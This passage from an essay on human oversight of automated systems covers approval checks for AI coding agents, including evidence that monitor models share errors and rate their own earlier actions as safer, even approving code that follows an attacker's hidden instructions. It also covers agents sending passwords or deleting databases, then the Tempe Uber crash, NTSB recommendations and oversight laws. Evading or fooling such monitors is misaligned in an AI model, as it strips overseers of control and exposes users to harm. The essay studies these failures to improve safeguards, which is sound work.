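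Checking a command's effects after it runs can be too late to prevent harm. YoloFS, an earlier tool, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. In the hidden-harm test, 35.3% of its dangerous tasks still ended in harm. On the broader tasks it did slightly worse than no approval at all, because nobody can take back a password that the agent has already sent. Caper avoids this by cutting off the network while it tests a command, so it can't show what the command would do to an outside service. A malicious program might also detect the test and behave well until it is over.

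People who have to bypass a safeguard can at least make the bypass temporary and record it, as the standards for process plants require. Some coding agents partly do this. According to Salerno and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish between approving an action once and approving it for the session or longer. If a programmer's rule for an afternoon of tests expired with the session, it would not still let the agent run any Python script months later. No one seems to have measured how much harm such expiry dates prevent, but they require very little effort from the user.

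### When the check fails too

An automated check can become the next safeguard that people trust too much. By November 12, 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started by default in a mode that uses such a check, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but a user who has seen no prompts for months may not be ready to do so. Users may also give the agent riskier work because they expect the check to catch mistakes.

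How much this matters depends on what the check replaces. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, and the check let through 11%. Users like those testers would have to let their agents attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before the check left them worse off. Someone who reads every prompt carefully has no such margin, and Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for such a person.

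A language model that checks an agent may make the same mistakes as the agent, because the agent is also a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies, and that the errors of more accurate models are more alike. A model from Google and one from Writer chose the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

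Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. An approval system can do better by blocking an action if any one of several checks flags it. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. But this rule also causes more false alarms, because one mistaken flag is enough to block an action.

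Models can also judge their own actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models to judge actions such as code changes. The models rated an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when it was presented in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

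That result supports Anthropic's decision to have a separate classifier judge the commands without the agent's explanations. This design should prevent this bias, but not mistakes that both models learned in training.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate already includes some of those shared mistakes, because the 52 test cases were real errors by its agents. The 11% from the experiment with testers is weaker evidence about them, since the dangerous commands there were planted rather than proposed by the agent. But the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any mistake that the agent, the check and the people all overlooked.

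Human reviewers may not catch the commands that the check misses, since Anthropic's testers caught few of them. A control that works the same way for every command, such as a sandbox or a delay before deletion, complements the check better because it doesn't depend on interpreting the command correctly. It can still fail if someone sets it up wrongly. Anthropic's test machines, for example, were supposed to be isolated but had internet access.

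## Who is held responsible when the monitor fails

A company that switches off a safeguard benefits immediately, through fewer false alarms or faster work. Its potential losses depend on who pays for the accidents that follow. If the human monitor takes most of the blame, the company loses less by removing the safeguard, but the danger to everyone else is the same.

### How blame changes the developer's costs

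The invented figures for the automatic brake can show how large this effect might be. With the brake on, false stops cost 100 units and the remaining accidents cost 50*m*, where *m* is the chance that the monitor misses a danger. With the brake off, accidents cost 5,000*m*. Suppose that the developer bears the whole cost of the false stops, for example through delays to its testing, but only a share *s* of the cost of accidents. Removing the brake then saves the developer money if

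5,000*ms* < 100 + 50*ms*, or *s* < 100 / (4,950*m*)

| Chance that the monitor misses the danger (*m*) | Removing the brake pays if the developer bears less than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% of accident costs |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 4% |

If the monitor misses half of the dangers and the developer bears 3% of accident costs, the developer loses about 101 units with the brake and 75 without it. Everyone together loses 125 with the brake and 2,500 without it.

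However, holding the monitor responsible doesn't necessarily make the company less responsible. A court can punish the monitor and still make the company pay full compensation. Blaming the monitor reduces the company's risk from disabling a safety feature only if the company then escapes a consequence it would otherwise have faced, such as a prosecution, a lawsuit or stricter rules.

### The prosecution in Tempe

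Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), but the only criminal case was against the safety driver.

Tempe is in Maricopa County, which had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. The case went to nearby Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote on March 4, 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether she found the evidence too weak or the law unsuited to the case. She wrote it eight months before the NTSB published its final report on Uber's safety failings.

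Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She warned that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen and when.

Maricopa County charged the safety driver with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for any economic loss to the victims. It left open whether the offence would ultimately be a felony or a misdemeanour.

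NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the defence asked at the hearing for six months of unsupervised probation. The defence said that Uber should share the blame because it had put the driver in the car without a second employee. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," her lawyer said. The prosecutor replied that the driver "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

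They also disagreed about what she had been looking at. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a messaging program that Uber employees used, on a work phone on her knee. If so, her employer's software had distracted her, which would strengthen the case that Uber shared the blame. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone was the distraction. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the two accounts.

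### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, which can sound like a verdict. But the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its purpose is to prevent the next accident, and none of its six recommendations concerned punishing drivers. By April 2026, their status was as follows:

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
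|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require developers that test on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how developers monitor their safety drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | Open, awaiting response |
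| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same measures | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving division | Finish setting up its safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The four open entries come from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, and the two closing dates come from the agency's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Another developer had bought Uber's division before the NTSB closed the last recommendation.

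The NTSB (2019) issued the recommendations in December 2019 and asked for answers within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied in March that it did not think mandatory reports were appropriate at the time. It said that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. The lack of an agreed test makes it hard for a regulator to approve or reject a safety plan, but it is a weaker reason not to collect the plans or ask how a company checks that its drivers are watching the road.

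An order that Arizona's governor issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain conditions, such as being able to stop safely if the system failed. The state had no process for verifying these statements. Companies with a person in the car were exempt, so Uber submitted nothing. The exemption makes sense only if that person is a dependable safeguard, and companies didn't have to show that.

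Pennsylvania took a different approach after the crash. Its July 2018 guidance asks developers how they will deal with tired or inattentive drivers. For tests above 25 mph, it requires either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a lone driver. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and officials asked each of them for more information before approving one. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules improve safety.

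The NTSB has since made similar recommendations about cars sold to the public. After the two BlueCruise crashes, it asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving, which would prevent owners from turning it off at those times.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can shield a machine and the organisation behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator takes most of the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

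One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident. Even so, news reports focused on human error.

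Elish's other main example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model. Elish adds that the autopilot had behaved as certified. Certification requires only that it give the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failure in the handover counts as the pilot's failure.

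The operator doesn't always take the blame. Patients harmed by the Therac-25 sued its manufacturer, and a newspaper blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish suggests that the operators weren't blamed because the overdoses became public only after months of inquiries had identified the manufacturer's fault, and because the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

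The Tempe crash fits the concept only partly. Elish notes that within days, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the driver. The driver had no control over Volvo's disabled automatic braking, the late alert or the decision to remove the second operator from the car. But her brake pedal worked, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Elish wrote before that finding, when it was still uncertain what the driver had been doing.

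Elish's article is about how the public and the press assign blame, not about legal liability. It gives reasons to suspect that their judgments influence courts and investigators but does not measure how often.

### The case for holding the monitor responsible

The driver in Tempe had taken a paid job protecting other people. She had been trained, knew that phones were forbidden and spent a third of the trip looking down. Maricopa County attorney Rachel Mitchell said that the driver "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets" (BusinessLIVE, 2023). A rule that excused her because monitoring is hard would give other monitors less reason to try to pay attention.

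Le and Kunz's experiments give some evidence that accountability works, and Waymo's figures suggest that monitoring an automated car isn't hopeless. The research on vigilance explains why a person might overlook a pedestrian after a long, uneventful drive, but a person can still avoid streaming a television show while monitoring.

Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught, though, and Uber rarely looked at its recordings. Prosecution only after a fatal crash is a remote threat to someone who has used a phone on many trips without crashing. Regular checks with modest penalties would probably change behaviour more, and only the employer can carry them out. Punishment also does little to prevent lapses that a person isn't aware of.

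The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could both have been right, because a driver can be at fault for looking away even if a company with many drivers can be nearly certain that one of them eventually will. In his concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg of the NTSB criticised the driver for using a phone she knew was prohibited, but he also called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and faulted Uber for not checking its cameras. Charging the driver is consistent with that view, but leaving the company's decisions unexamined in court is harder to defend.

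### Laws that require human oversight

Governments often respond to risky automated systems by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 of these policy documents and found two flaws. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests that people can't. As a result, the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shift responsibility from the officials who chose the systems to the staff who operate them.

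Green cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court warned that such scores could be inaccurate and biased. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it must not change the sentence, and that if it may, the judge's discretion is a poor remedy, because studies find that judges often override such scores in harsh or racially biased ways.

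In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that agencies can praise an algorithm when it works and blame its operators when it doesn't.

Instead, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. To meet this standard, Uber would have needed evidence that one person could watch the road for a whole shift. Green may be too pessimistic about oversight in general, since the participants in Yan's experiment refused most of an assistant's overreaching actions. But that result supports testing each arrangement, as Green's proposal requires. According to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability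 Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), many US policymakers still treat a human reviewer as the default safeguard.

The European Union's AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

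This puts duties on the companies as well as the monitor. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, but it requires only that the system enable people to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so awareness alone is unlikely to help much. The article sets no minimum rate at which monitors must detect errors, although a provider could measure their detection rate by planting errors.

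Under the Act's original timetable, these rules would apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates.

### Laws that release the person in the seat

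Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants a car authorised as self-driving must accept responsibility for how the car drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding. They must still take over when the car signals them to, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

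In the developer's calculation, the Act raises *s*, the share of accident costs that the company bears. But it would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, because it counts a car as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and that was her job. Owners using partial automation such as Autopilot or BlueCruise also remain responsible for the driving.

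This distinction is sensible, because a company shouldn't be able to call a car self-driving while relying on someone to catch its mistakes. But it also gives companies a reason to keep selling nearly self-driving cars as driver assistance, since the driver then stays legally responsible. If they do, the people with the hardest monitoring jobs would get the least protection.

### Who answers for an approved command

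Neither law was written for a programmer who approves a harmful command from an AI agent. Ordinary coding isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not normally apply to coding agents. It could apply if a company used an agent for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants. The company would then have to choose suitable people to oversee the agent, and an approve button alone would be hard to defend as effective oversight.

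Under a rule modelled on the British Act, responsibility would depend on what the provider had told the user. If the provider had said that its automated check meant the user did not need to watch the agent, the provider would be responsible for what the check let through. If the product asked the user to approve each action, the user would be responsible for the actions they approved. A provider could then avoid responsibility by asking for more approvals, which would make approval fatigue worse.

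Elish's comparison with the Therac-25 suggests that a fairer test is whether the person could have known of the danger. Someone who approves the deletion of a live database after reading a clear warning has chosen to delete it, but someone who approves `make clean` without any sign of what it will delete is closer to the Therac-25's operators. An approver has less excuse than a safety driver for not looking, but looking helps only if the prompt shows what the action will do.

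Courts commonly judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a user who did the same could argue that the mistake was normal. A court might answer that a common mistake can still be careless. The result also counts against a provider that relies on human approval, because published evidence of how often approval fails is now available to it.

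Amazon blamed user error for the outage linked to its coding agent, while Crane blamed the agent and Railway for the PocketOS deletion. A permission prompt leaves a record that a particular person clicked "allow". In such disputes, that record can protect the provider from blame, even when the prompt did little to keep the user's files safe.
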